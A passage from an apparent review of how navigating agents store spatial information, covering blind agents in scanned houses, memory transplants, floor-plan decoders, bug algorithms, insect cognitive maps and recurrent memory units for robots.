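The researchers analysed 7,978 decisions by five agents to find out what made them return to one patch instead of another. They defined each decision as the moment 50 steps before the agent ate. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and these were by far the two strongest predictors. To a smaller extent, they avoided patches where they had met predators or had already eaten a lot, and favoured those where their estimate of their own position had been poor. Closeness to water made no detectable difference.

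These preferences depend on facts that were usually out of sight when the agent chose, so they are good evidence of memory. However, the statistical model of these preferences accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in choices, by a standard approximate measure.

Replacing the recurrent layer with a feedforward one confirmed that the agents needed internal state. Agents without it often got stuck in small loops and survived for far fewer steps. A recurrent network with 64 units also did much worse than the one with 512.

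#### What the memory contained

To find out what the recurrent units stored, the researchers trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position from the activity of all 512 units at one moment. They fitted each decoder to the first three quarters of an episode and tested it on the rest, in arenas that the agent had not trained in.

The decoders recovered the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, both for the current step and for steps up to 50 to 100 earlier or later. They did no better than chance at recovering position in a body-centred frame. One decoder worked across many arenas, probably because every arena had the same size and orientation. The shared orientation in effect gave the agent a compass. Decoding was somewhat more accurate in networks from which the researchers had removed about 90 per cent of the weights.

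Being able to predict an agent's future positions is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. An agent walking steadily towards a lake will probably still be on that course some steps later, so its current movement partly predicts its future position even if it has no plan.

The position code also depended on the additional training target. When the researchers removed that target, decoding fell to chance. The agents still moved in much the same way, and they did as well as before in small arenas but worse in large ones. The paper presents memory-guided behaviour as something that emerged without a built-in model of the world. That is a fair description of the return to food patches, but not of the position code, because the network had been trained to report its position. The agents trained without the target may still have kept track of where they were, since a linear decoder can miss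 information stored in a more complicated form.

The researchers decoded the agent's own position, but not the positions of the patches. They also could not log the exact locations of trees, rocks and lakes, so they could not study in detail how much the agents relied on landmarks to navigate. The evidence that the agents remembered food locations therefore comes from their routes and the patches they chose.

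## Maps found inside trained agents

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* found that an agent's position in ForageWorld could be decoded from its recurrent units only if training had required the agent to report that position. A position is also much less than a map, which must include the layout, such as which rooms connect. Researchers have several ways of looking for a map inside a network, and each can mislead.

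### How researchers look for a map

The most common method is to train a second network, a decoder, to predict some fact about the world from the agent's internal state. Researchers freeze the agent first so that training the decoder cannot change it. If the decoder succeeds in buildings that are new to both networks, the agent's internal state probably contains information about those buildings. The agent may still not use that information.

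The result also depends on the decoder, because a linear one can only add up weighted activities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried to decode the contents of each grid cell from the activity of a language model moving through the grid. A small multi-layer decoder was right about 70 per cent of the time and a linear one about 39 per cent. Even the better decoder found only a coarse map. It usually located the agent and the goal to within a few cells but recovered little detail about the walls, which an agent would need to plan a route.

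A powerful decoder can produce a map with details that are missing from the agent's internal state. If it trains on hundreds of houses, it learns that corridors usually have two parallel walls, and it can then draw a plausible floor plan from very little information. Researchers therefore often repeat the test on an untrained network with the same design but random weights, moved along the same path. Random recurrent connections also keep traces of past inputs, so only the difference in decoding accuracy between the two networks is evidence that the agent learned to store anything.

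In a transplant, researchers copy one agent's internal state into a second agent and check whether the second agent navigates better than with an empty memory. This shows whether the copied information is good enough to navigate by. But if the second agent has trained on transplanted memories, it may have learned to use information that the first agent stored but did not use.

To find out which parts of its internal state an agent relies on, researchers can set some units to zero, replace their activity with noise or scramble their output connections, and then measure how much performance drops. For example, Banino and colleagues silenced the grid-like units that had emerged from path-integration training. Any large disturbance can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, so a drop in performance is weak evidence that the agent relies on those units unless an equally large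 disturbance to other units does less harm.

Interfering with a network's internal state can also reveal how it tracks its position. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) erased the internal traces of all earlier moves at successive layers of networks trained on sequences of places and directions. A network trained on foraging no longer needed those traces by the eighth layer, which suggests that it had already combined the moves into an estimate of its position. Networks trained on route planning appeared to keep adding up the moves instead of using a stable internal map.

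### A blind agent in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) looked for maps in agents that had no camera, sense of touch or collision sensor. The agents moved through 3D scans of real houses in steps of 0.25 m and turns of 10°. At every step, an agent received its exact position and heading relative to its starting point, along with the goal's coordinates in the same frame.

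The simulator supplies this agent's pose, so the agent does not need path integration. The agent also knows where the goal is, so it does not need to search. It lacks only knowledge of the walls and furniture between it and the goal.

The network had three recurrent layers of 512 units each and no component designed for maps. It trained for about two billion steps in 483 houses. It received a reward of 2.5 points for stopping within 0.2 m of the goal, plus one point for every metre by which it shortened the remaining walk. The researchers then tested it in 18 new houses on 1,008 trips of 1.2 to 30 m, leaving out trips that were nearly straight lines.

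The agent reached the goal on 95.1 per cent of these trips, with a path efficiency of 62.9 per cent. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, averaged over all trips, with failed trips counted as zero. A sighted agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded about as often (94.0 per cent) but took much shorter routes, with an efficiency of 83.0 per cent.

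Simple wall following cannot account for the blind agent's score. A "bug" algorithm heads straight for the goal, follows any wall it hits until it gets past, and then heads for the goal again. Wijmans and colleagues tested a version that was told at each wall whether left or right was better. It always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46 per cent.

The blind agent spent most of its time near walls, although its reward favoured speed. It also learned to detect collisions. A linear decoder could determine from the agent's internal state whether the last move had hit something with 98 per cent accuracy, and with 96 per cent accuracy from only ten of the network's 3,072 memory values. An agent without a collision sensor can notice a bump only by comparing its position before and after a forward move, so it has to remember at least its previous position.

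### How far back the memory reaches

Wijmans and colleagues measured how much of the past the agent used by rebuilding its internal state at every step from only the last *k* observations. With *k* = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal, even though it still received its pose and the goal's coordinates. Its performance kept improving until *k* reached about 1,000 steps. The agent travelled 89 m on average in that many steps, which is about 356 full forward moves, so most of the steps must have been turns or collisions.

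The agent had not trained with a shortened memory, so some of the drop in performance could come from the unfamiliar condition. The researchers also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These agents did better than the one whose memory was cut after training, but even with a limit of 256 steps they did not match an agent with no limit. Longer limits would have needed too much computing power. The evidence that the agent needs more than 256 steps is therefore strong, but the figure of 1,000 is a rougher estimate.

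The researchers also trained agents in a single house, with coordinates measured from a fixed point in that house instead of from the agent's starting point. These agents stopped following walls and learned the shortest routes, with a path efficiency of 99 per cent. They reached the goal every time in their own house and never in a new one.

This control used a single house and fixed coordinates, and both changes matter. Together they give every position the same surroundings in every episode, so the weights can store the right move for each position and goal. When the house changes, or the origin moves with the starting point, the same coordinates can be open floor in one episode and a wall in the next. The agent can only find out which during the episode, and it has to keep that information in its internal state.

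### Passing the memory to a second agent

In the transplant experiment, a blind agent first travelled from a start to a goal in an unfamiliar house. Wijmans and colleagues then put a second blind agent at the same start and gave it the first agent's final internal state. The second agent had the same design and had trained separately to use such memories. The house was also new to the second agent, so everything it initially knew about the house came from the first agent's trip.

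The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. Two controls show that the memory explains only part of this gain.

| Second agent's memory at the start | Path efficiency | Detour removal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 72% | 0.21 |
| From an untrained network led along the same path | about 72% | 0.23 |
| From the trained agent | 85.0% | 0.52 |

The memory therefore adds about 13 points of efficiency, not 22. Some of the remaining difference exists because the researchers could run the second trip only when the first had succeeded. Leaving out the failures, which score zero, raises the first agent's efficiency to about 66 per cent.

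The last column measures how much the first agent's path strayed from the second agent's, minus how much the second's strayed from the first's. It is high when only the first agent wandered off. Wijmans and colleagues marked detours by hand in 216 trips and found at least one in 62 per cent of them. The average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m, so removing detours makes the path much shorter.

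The transplanted memory was just as useful for the return trip. The second agent could have made this trip and skipped the first agent's detours without a map, by reversing a remembered list of moves and deleting the dead ends. Better evidence for a map comes from trips on which the first agent had been less efficient than average. On these trips, the second agent passed through places that the first had never visited. Points on its route were on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path on the way out and 0.55 m on the way back.

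These distances are only a step or two, so the shortcuts were mostly small, such as crossing a room diagonally instead of following two of its walls. Still, the second agent could not have taken them by replaying the first agent's moves. It must have inferred that the floor in between was free, either from the memory or from knowledge of typical rooms stored in its weights.

The researchers also switched off the second agent's pose signal, leaving it with the transplanted memory and its own actions. It could often complete trips of up to about 5 m. Because its movements were noise-free, it could track its position by counting them, as long as it accounted for collisions.

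### Drawing a floor plan from the memory

Wijmans and colleagues next trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the first agent's final internal state. The plan marked which places were free to walk on, and the decoder had to predict only those within 2.5 m of where the agent had been. The researchers scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. If two plans each mark 100 squares and share 50, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 33 per cent.

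The average overlap was 32.5 per cent for the trained agent, compared with 12.5 per cent for an untrained network led along the same path. The decoder could often draw places the agent had never reached. For instance, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to add a parallel wall to make a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that this ability comes partly from the decoder, which had learned what houses look like. But both networks had the same kind of decoder, so the 20-point difference comes from the agent.

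Another set of decoders predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For a point 100 steps back, the typical error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for decoders that received the memory of a different trip. The errors were larger for places on detours, so the agent seems to forget the parts of its path that did not help it reach the goal. This may partly explain why the second agent took a more direct route, since it didn't have to recognize a detour as a mistake if the memory held little trace of it.

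This kind of forgetting is consistent with the memory theorem, but it limits how the agent's memory could be used. If someone wanted to send the robot into a side room it had wandered through, its memory of that room might be poor.

Decoders could also predict the agent's position ten steps ahead better than chance, but not much further ahead. They made their largest errors when the agent was about to turn back. An agent that knew a route led to a dead end would not have taken it, so its memory is unlikely to have encoded the turn back before the agent reached the dead end.

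### Agents that can see

The researchers then applied the floor-plan test to an agent with a depth camera. They could not use the transplant because a sighted agent already takes nearly the shortest route, so a second agent would have little to improve.

| Measure of the decoded floor plan | Trained sighted agent | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true plan | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy, averaged over free and blocked places | 61.8% | 53.1% |

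The untrained network scored higher on overlap and the trained agent on balanced accuracy, so Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence for or against a map. Balanced accuracy may be the more informative measure. If 40 per cent of an area is free floor, a decoder that has learned nothing about the layout can mark the whole area as free and get an overlap of 40 per cent, but its balanced accuracy will be 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The untrained network's scores look somewhat like this, so the trained agent probably did store a little about the layout, though in a form much harder to decode than the blind agent's.

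Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the task offers no easier solution. A sighted agent can see an obstacle and steer around it, but a blind agent has to remember it or hit it again. They add that a sighted agent may keep a sparser record, such as which places connect to which, and use its camera for the details.

### Place-like units in a maze that never changes

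Agents that navigate by camera can also develop units that respond to places. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) trained an agent to find an invisible goal in a maze of 19×19 tiles. The walls and goal stayed in the same place in every episode, and only the starting position was random. Since the obstacles all looked alike, a single view was often not enough to determine the agent's location.

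The agent's memory imitated the hippocampal region CA3. The network reduced each image to 16 features and set a high threshold, so that each feature was active only about 2.5 per cent of the time. Every feature had its own chain of 71 units. When a feature became active, it switched on the first eight units of its chain, and this activity moved one unit along at each step until it ran off the end. The activity's position in the chain therefore recorded how long ago the agent had seen the feature.

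The researchers fixed the connections within the chains and trained only those leading into and out of them. In effect, the memory held only a few salient sights from the last 71 steps.

The agent reached the goal in 86 per cent of episodes. Agents with shorter chains were much less reliable, and one with almost no chain never learned to reach the goal consistently. A standard recurrent network that received the same sparse features reached it in 56 per cent of episodes. When Lin and colleagues removed the threshold and gave the memory the full set of signals, the standard network succeeded in 93 per cent of episodes and the chains in 71 per cent.

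Like place cells, many units in the agent with chains became active in one part of the maze, and the network's overall activity was more alike in places that were close together. The standard network with full signals did not develop such units, although it navigated at least as well. Similarly, in the experiments on grid cells, nearly all networks learned path integration but few developed grids. Place-like units depend on the architecture, so their absence does not show that an agent cannot track its position.

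To test whether the agent used its place-like units, the researchers scrambled the outputs of 32 of the 128 units in the first layer after the memory. Scrambling the 32 units that carried the most information about position lowered the success rate by 4.9 per cent and lengthened the average trip from 1,065 to 2,794 frames (about 133 to 349 actions). Scrambling the 32 with the least information had no effect.

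The control is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured spatial information per time step, which rises with a unit's overall activity. The units with the lowest scores may have been nearly silent. If so, scrambling their outputs would do no harm, whatever they encoded. The intervention shows that the agent depends on the informative units, but not that it does so because they signal place.

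A unit late in a chain is also tied to one place by the agent's habits. If the agent always takes the same path after a certain landmark, it is always in the same spot 40 steps later. If it varied its path, the unit would be active all over the maze. Lin and colleagues observed that the trained agent first went to the bottom right corner from almost anywhere and then followed a habitual path to the goal.

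This agent's memory is therefore closer to knowledge of a familiar route than to a map. When the researchers moved the goal or blocked the usual paths, the agent needed about 50 million more frames of training to adapt. It had needed roughly 350 million at first, so it had learned something reusable about the maze. But an agent with a usable map should find a detour without retraining.

### Injecting a memory of a good route

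In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained an agent in a maze that changed every episode. The maze was a 10×10 grid with obstacles in about 30 per cent of its cells, and the agent saw only the 3×3 cells around it. It moved up, down, left or right, so it needed no sense of heading. Each time it reached the goal, it went back to the start with its internal state intact, and training rewarded a short path on the last attempt. In 10,000 new mazes, the agent reached the goal 96 per cent of the time, and its last path scored 0.92 for closeness to the best possible.

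The researchers looked for a link between the agent's 128 recurrent units and the paths it took. They turned each path into a small grey image and searched for combinations of units whose activity rose and fell with combinations of pixels. The ten strongest pairs of combinations had correlations above 0.8. For a partly randomized network, only the first few pairs were strongly correlated.

These correlations link the internal state to the shape of the agent's path, not to the layout of the maze. Jin and Jia also filtered out the agent's wandering and collected the activity while it repeated a nearly optimal loop. A network that had only memorized its current route would probably give similar correlations.

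The researchers' interventions are more informative. An agent in a new maze usually took about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but about 50 when they gave it an internal state that matched the best route through that maze. It was just as fast when they kept only the combinations in that state most strongly linked to the path and replaced the rest with noise. When they replaced those combinations with noise and kept the rest, it took about 250 steps again.

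A small part of the internal state is thus enough to guide the agent along a good route. It is less clear how much removing that part harms the agent. Going back to 250 steps means only that the agent lost the benefit of the injection and learned the maze at its normal speed. According to the introduction, disturbing these combinations doubles the length of the agent's path and halves its success rate, but there are no numbers for either claim in the results section.

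The experiment also can't distinguish a map from a stored route, because the agent always travelled between the same start and goal after the injection. If the researchers had moved the goal or blocked a passage, an agent with a map could have found another way from memory, while an agent with a stored route would have had to explore.

### Is mapping a natural outcome of learning to navigate?

Wijmans and colleagues suggest that mapping may be a natural solution to navigation for both animals and machines. They compare it to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar organs, such as eyes, because they face the same problem. Their results partly support this. The network had no spatial components and was not trained to draw maps, yet its memory contained usable information about a house's layout.

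The researchers deliberately used blind agents to rule out every solution except memory. Blind agents with perfect knowledge of their pose are rare, which weakens the argument from convergence, because that argument is strongest when the problem is common. Most animals and robots can see or otherwise sense obstacles from a distance, and the same test was inconclusive for sighted agents. The results better fit the narrower claim that agents learn to store the parts of a layout that they need but cannot sense when they need them.

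Although the blind agent received no reward in the test houses, its training reward may also have helped it learn to store a layout. That reward depended on how much each move shortened the walking route to the goal around the walls, so the agent got feedback at every step on whether it was heading for a dead end. An agent rewarded only at the goal might not have learned to store a layout so readily. Jin and Jia's agent did learn from its final paths alone, though in much smaller mazes.

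Some agents navigate with spatial knowledge that falls short of a map. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied transformers that could look up stored memories of a new gridworld. Their internal representations came to reflect straight-line geometry, including the angle from the current place to the goal. The agents showed no signs of planning a route step by step through the places in between, though in an open grid the direction to the goal is often all an agent needs.

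What a network learns about space also depends on the behaviour of the agent that supplies its experience. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) trained the same predictive network on the paths of simulated agents that either explored or pursued rewards. The network developed a spatially organized internal code from exploratory paths, but reward-driven paths disrupted that organization. Training on the paths of real mice produced a similar contrast. If this holds for agents that learn from their own behaviour, training them only to reach goals quickly could make them less likely to form a general map.

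Even the blind agents do not meet the strictest definition of a cognitive map, which O'Keefe and Nadel set out in 1978. That definition requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is. The simulator always told the blind agents their position, except in the short trips from memory alone. For sighted agents, a record of which places connect would be enough to plan routes, and the floor-plan decoder could easily have missed such a record. To look for it, researchers would have to train a decoder to predict whether two places connect and the walking distance between them.

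## When little memory is enough, and when an explicit map helps

The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues stored parts of a house's layout, although the simulator always gave them their own position and the goal's. Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) proved in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles* that a robot with this information can reach any reachable goal without storing a layout, even if it detects obstacles only by touch.

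### Bug algorithms

In bug algorithms, the robot is a point that moves on a plane and can store a few numbers. The first of these algorithms, Bug1, works as follows.

1. Go straight towards the goal. On hitting an obstacle, remember the hit point.
2. Follow the obstacle's edge all the way round to the hit point, keeping track of the place on the edge that is closest to the goal.
3. Go back to that closest place by the shorter way along the edge, leave the obstacle there, and return to step 1.

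Besides the hit point, the robot stores the closest place to the goal so far and the distances it has walked since the hit point and since that place. It compares the two distances to find the shorter way back to the closest place. The robot clears these numbers at the next obstacle, so it needs no more memory for fifty obstacles than for one.

The method works because the robot always leaves an obstacle at a point closer to the goal than where it hit the obstacle, and gets closer still before it hits the next one. It therefore never returns to an obstacle it has left. If the straight line to the goal from the closest point leads into the obstacle, the goal is unreachable and the robot can stop.

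The price is a longer walk. If D is the straight-line distance from start to goal and p₁, p₂ and so on are the perimeters of the obstacles near the goal (those that reach within a distance D of it), the path is never longer than

D + 1.5 × (p₁ + p₂ + …)

In their second method, Bug2, the robot leaves an obstacle as soon as it again meets the straight line from start to goal, at a point closer to the goal and with a clear way ahead. If the goal is 40 m away, behind two rectangular blocks with perimeters of 30 m each, the robot travels at most 130 m with Bug1. With Bug2 it travels at most 100 m, and about 70 m on average. But Bug2 can produce long paths when the start or the goal lies inside a winding obstacle. If the line crosses the obstacle ten times, the robot may pass the same stretch of wall up to five times.

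More memory would not improve the worst case by much. Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that, for any method, some arrangement of obstacles forces a path of at least about D plus one full perimeter per obstacle. Their proof starts the robot at the closed end of a corridor that opens away from the goal. After the robot finishes, the proof deletes every stretch of wall that it never touched. The robot would have moved the same way without those stretches, so its path is long compared with the perimeter of the remaining wall. The argument also covers a robot that maps everything it touches, because it assumes only that the robot never has complete information. On a first trip through unknown terrain, a map could therefore at best lower the guarantee from 1.5 perimeters per obstacle to one.

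Typical trips leave more room for improvement, and the blind agent took shorter routes than a bug algorithm. Bug algorithms also depend on good position information. A robot whose path integration is off by 1.7 m after 100 m may walk past its hit point without recognizing it. Bug1 doesn't need coordinates if the robot can measure its distance and direction to the goal, for instance from a radio beacon there. Neither method helps a robot that has to search for the goal.

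### Using the world as its own model

A bug robot follows the wall and keeps no record of its shape. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots in general do better to use the world as its own model, sensing what they need when they need it, than to build an internal description and plan with it. A description takes effort to build, contains mistakes and goes out of date when somebody moves a chair. Madani and colleagues, who defend maps, accept that planning under uncertainty is intractable in general and that simple strategies succeed in many environments.

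A robot can vacuum a floor with little memory because the order in which it covers the floor hardly matters. *Navigability with Imperfect Information* (Deuser and Naumov, 2017) describes a Roomba vacuum cleaner that turned when it hit a wall, spun when it found dirt, and used its memory only for the cleaning schedule. A competing machine, the Neato, scanned the room first and used the scan to navigate.

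Deuser and Naumov also point out that memoryless routes cannot always be joined. Suppose a robot can get from the office to the lift by turning left at every grey junction, and from the lift to the printer by turning right at every grey junction. Each trip has a memoryless policy, but the whole trip may not, because at a grey junction the robot must know whether it has already been to the lift. One bit of internal state solves the problem. An agent that remembers its whole history can always combine two consecutive trips if it can make each one separately.

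### The dispute over maps in insects

Ants and bees travel long distances with very small brains, so they are an obvious test of how well an animal can navigate without a map. According to the review *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators agree that a map at least places several locations in a single coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two of them.

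Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, simulated an insect without a cognitive map. The insect stores a vector from the nest to each feeder, and a set of landmarks, each linked to a compass direction in which to walk. It does not store the landmarks' order or positions. A small network represents the insect's current motivation (going out or coming home, feeder A or feeder B), and this determines which memories can affect its movements. The insect keeps track of its position, but only the path integration system can use that information.

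The simulated insect still takes shortcuts. Suppose feeder A is 100 m east of the nest and feeder B is 100 m north. The insect reaches A, finds no food and switches to B. Its path integrator subtracts its current vector, (100, 0), from the stored vector for B, (0, 100), and gets (−100, 100), so it walks 141 m north-west along a line it has never travelled. The same subtraction guides it from the nest to B. The ants studied by Voegeli and colleagues could have found their shortcut this way. The review *Navigating space and the developing mind* applies similar reasoning to the rats studied by Edward Tolman, the psychologist who introduced the term "cognitive map", and concludes that their shortcuts did not strictly prove that they had one.

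Displaced bees are a harder case. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes bees that researchers caught leaving a feeder, carried elsewhere in a dark box and tracked by radar. The bees first flew the vector that would have led home from the feeder, then searched. Finally, they flew straight for several hundred metres to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive, although neither was visible when they set off. Path integration cannot explain that last flight. Cruse and Wehner's simulated bee also flies the vector and then searches, but it gets home by happening to meet a familiar landmark linked to a homeward direction.

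The review *Navigation outside of the box* treats the radar evidence as demonstrating map-like behaviour, partly because how often bees took shortcuts between feeders depended on the effort required. Allen Cheung and other insect researchers argued in 2014 that there was still no convincing evidence that honeybees use a cognitive map. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, continued to argue that they do, proposing that bees store aerial pictures linked to compass directions and that these pictures form a network of located places.

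Some insects have an ability between navigating with little memory and using an explicit map: they can recall stored vectors at familiar places. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* describes a model of a brain region that insects use for steering. The model navigates successfully without a map, but it cannot recall a stored vector when presented with a familiar view. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home. They regard this as a foundation for a map made of vectors, but still call the existence of cognitive maps in insects "highly contentious". Recalling vectors place by place would explain a lot of an insect's navigation, whether or not it ever combines them in one frame.

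### A foraging task with moving barriers

The case for a map is strongest when an agent makes many trips through the same changing place. Madani and colleagues tested this with a foraging agent that travels to food every day and sees only the four cells next to it. The main experiment used a 15×15 grid with barriers in 30 per cent of the cells. A tenth of the barriers moved each day, while the food stayed in one corner. The agent tracked its position by counting its moves, but 2 per cent of those moves went wrong.

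Most agents combined two strategies, switching to the second when the first failed or ran out of time. Some could smell the food, meaning they could always detect which moves would bring them closer to it. Others preferred the neighbouring cell they had visited least that day. The "path" agent repeated yesterday's moves from each cell. The table gives the number of steps to the food over 20 days in 50 environments.

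| Strategy | Mean | Median | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1,965 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| Random moves without stepping back | 536 | 329 | 5,700 |
| Least-visited cell | 250 | 198 | 1,500 |
| Path, then least-visited cell | 209 | 155 | 1,700 |
| Smell, then random without stepping back | 200 | 37 | 3,300 |
| Smell, then least-visited cell | 99 | 33 | 1,800 |
| Map, then least-visited cell | 80 | 35 | 1,700 |
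| Complete knowledge | 15.5 | 14 | 51 |

The map agent recorded what it saw in each cell and on which day, and learned how reliable memories of different ages were. If a tenth of the barriers move every day, a barrier it saw yesterday has about a 90 per cent chance of still being there, and one it saw two days ago about 81 per cent. To plan, it sampled a possible set of barriers using these probabilities, treated cells it had never seen as empty, and searched for a short route to the remembered food. When it met an unexpected barrier, it planned again.

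On a typical day, the map agent did no better than the agents that could smell the food. It did better on bad days, when smell led the others into dead ends. Much of the improvement came from a simpler kind of memory. When the smelling agent used a count of that day's visits instead of moving at random, its average fell from 200 steps to 99. The map agent averaged 80 steps without smell, even though it had to search for the food on the first day. An agent with smell, visit counts and a map averaged 56.

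None of the strategies was a bug algorithm, which would follow an obstacle's edge. When the smelling agent got stuck, it moved at random or towards less-visited cells, so the results probably understate what an agent with very little memory can do. Madani and colleagues also did not account for how much computation each strategy needed. After 20 days, the map agent's records held about 300 observations in the condition where nothing moved and no step went wrong, and about 500 in the main experiment. On a 25×25 grid they grew to about 1,700, and the agent planned about ten times a day.

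Two conditions determined whether the map was worth this cost:

- **Distance.** When no moves went wrong, the map agent's advantage over the agent that combined smell with random moves grew with the size of the grid, to more than 30 times fewer steps.
- **Position errors.** As more moves went wrong, the advantage shrank, and eventually the smelling agent won. At 2 per cent, an agent has a 74 per cent chance of making 15 moves without a slip but only a 13 per cent chance of making 100. After a slip, it records what it sees in the wrong cells. On some days the map agent remembered five or six food locations when there was only one.

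Changes in the environment hurt the agent that remembered a path much more than the agent that used a map. When nothing moved and no step went wrong, the map agent averaged 18 steps, the path agent 39, and the agent with smell and visit counts 70. In the main experiment, the path agent's average rose to 209. The map agent also had to keep learning. When the researchers stopped its memory from updating after day 10, its performance got worse as the barriers moved.

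### Recurrent memory that turns with the robot

Madani and colleagues designed the map agent's memory by hand. A recurrent network can learn what to store, but ordinary recurrent units have trouble updating an egocentric memory when the agent turns. If a robot sees a pillar three metres ahead and one metre to its left, then turns left by 90°, the pillar is now one metre ahead and three metres to its right. To compute the new coordinates, the network has to multiply the old ones by numbers that depend on the turn. A standard unit mostly adds the new input to a fixed mixture of its old activity, so it can only approximate this multiplication.

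Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, tested how well recurrent networks remember landmarks and their positions. A simulated robot moved at random and observed landmarks, each with one of two labels, while the network received the robot's exact movements. At the end, the network had to report each landmark's label and its position relative to the robot. Standard recurrent units recalled all the labels but misplaced the landmarks, especially those seen first. Newer designs that are good at remembering long sequences placed the landmarks even less accurately.

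Yang and colleagues added one multiplication. From the current input x_t, which includes the robot's speed and rate of turning, their unit computes a vector s_t and multiplies the new memory content g_t by it, element by element (⊙), before storing it:

s_t = W_s x_t + b_s

g_t = tanh( s_t ⊙ (W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b_g) )

Here h_{t−1} is the previous hidden activity, and the W and b terms are weights. With this change, the network placed early and late landmarks about equally well.

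They then trained a simulated robot with wheels on its legs to reach goals up to 30 m away. It had one forward-facing depth camera with a 10 m range. Like a bug robot, it always received the goal's position relative to itself. The table gives success rates in 120 new environments. The standard unit is an LSTM, a widely used design with gates that control what it keeps in memory.

| Environment | Standard unit | New unit |
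|---|---|---|
| Maze | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Pillars | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| Stairs | 33.1% | 82.8% |
| Pits | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Overall | 63.5% | 78.9% |

Yang and colleagues report an overall gain of 23.5 per cent over the standard units' rate, or about 15 percentage points. Four-fifths of that gain comes from the stairs. In the mazes, where one would expect memory to matter most, the gain was only about six points. The new unit's advantage also depended on a training method in which two networks learn from each other, and shrank to four points without it.

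In a separate comparison, the new design succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for a robot with an explicit local map and a record of its recent path, and 38.2 per cent for one that received its last four images together. Yang and colleagues report these differences as relative gains of 29.6 and 105 per cent. Replacing the four images with the new recurrent memory, and changing nothing else, raised the success rate from 38.2 to 66.3 per cent, which is good evidence that four images are too few.

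The result for the mapping robot is weaker evidence against maps, because its path record covered only about 20 m. In one maze it went back and forth in a corridor about 30 m long, which a map of the whole maze might have prevented. But the mapping robot could sense in all directions, while the recurrent one could only look ahead. With a two-minute time limit, the mapping robot's success rate fell below 60 per cent for trips of 40 m, while the recurrent robot's stayed above 70 per cent for trips of up to 120 m.

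The researchers also tested a real robot in an office where they had blocked some passages. With the new unit, it backed out of two dead ends and reached the goal, while with the standard unit it kept returning to the same dead ends. The robot navigated without a map, but a separate program tracked its position using laser measurements. The robot's memory fades exponentially and resets with each new goal. Yang and colleagues expect that trips of kilometres or hours would probably need more, such as a global map.

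### Graphs of remembered views

An agent without reliable position information can store places by how they look. Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2018), in *Semi-Parametric Topological Memory for Navigation*, gave an agent five minutes of video from a walk through an unfamiliar maze, with no record of the movements. The agent turned the video into a graph whose nodes are views, with no distances or angles. It linked views that followed each other in the video. It also linked views that a trained network predicted to be close together, which is a form of loop closure.

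To reach a goal given only as a picture, the agent finds the view in its graph that best matches the picture and the one that best matches its surroundings. It then computes the shortest path between the two and heads for the furthest view on that path that it is confident of reaching. It succeeded about three times as often as the best competing agent, but its competitors were weak by current standards, since later agents have learned new layouts within an episode.

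The graph grows with the length of the video and includes only places the walk passed through. As with any loop closure, perceptual aliasing can create false links, and the agent may then plan a route through a wall. Savinov and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing short sequences of views instead of single views. They also had the agent look for its current position near its previous one before searching the whole graph.

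### External memory for vision-language agents

Many recent agents use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text, and keep their memory outside the network. For example, the grid map in *NavHarness* and the house memories in *VTM-Nav* store places, while *Robo-Cortex* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly stores advice. Within an episode, it summarizes the agent's recent subtasks so that the agent doesn't keep repeating a failed move. After each episode, it writes general principles from what worked and what did not, and retrieves them later in similar situations. To limit memory size, it keeps the shortest successful attempts for each goal, or a varied set of failures if no attempt has succeeded.

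In a task where the agent had to find the place shown in a picture, it succeeded 41.3 per cent of the time, a small gain over the best earlier system's 38.6 per cent. Its path efficiency was 31.7 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for the earlier system. A version that kept adding to its advice during the test succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time, but it could learn from the test episodes, so 41.3 per cent is the fairer figure to compare.

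Each decision also takes a lot of computation, because the system proposes several plans, generates images of what each would lead to, and has a vision-language model judge them. Advice such as "check the doorway before turning back" can help in any house, but it doesn't record which rooms the agent has already searched in the current one. The agent depends on its short-term summary for that, and the summary covers only a limited number of recent subtasks.
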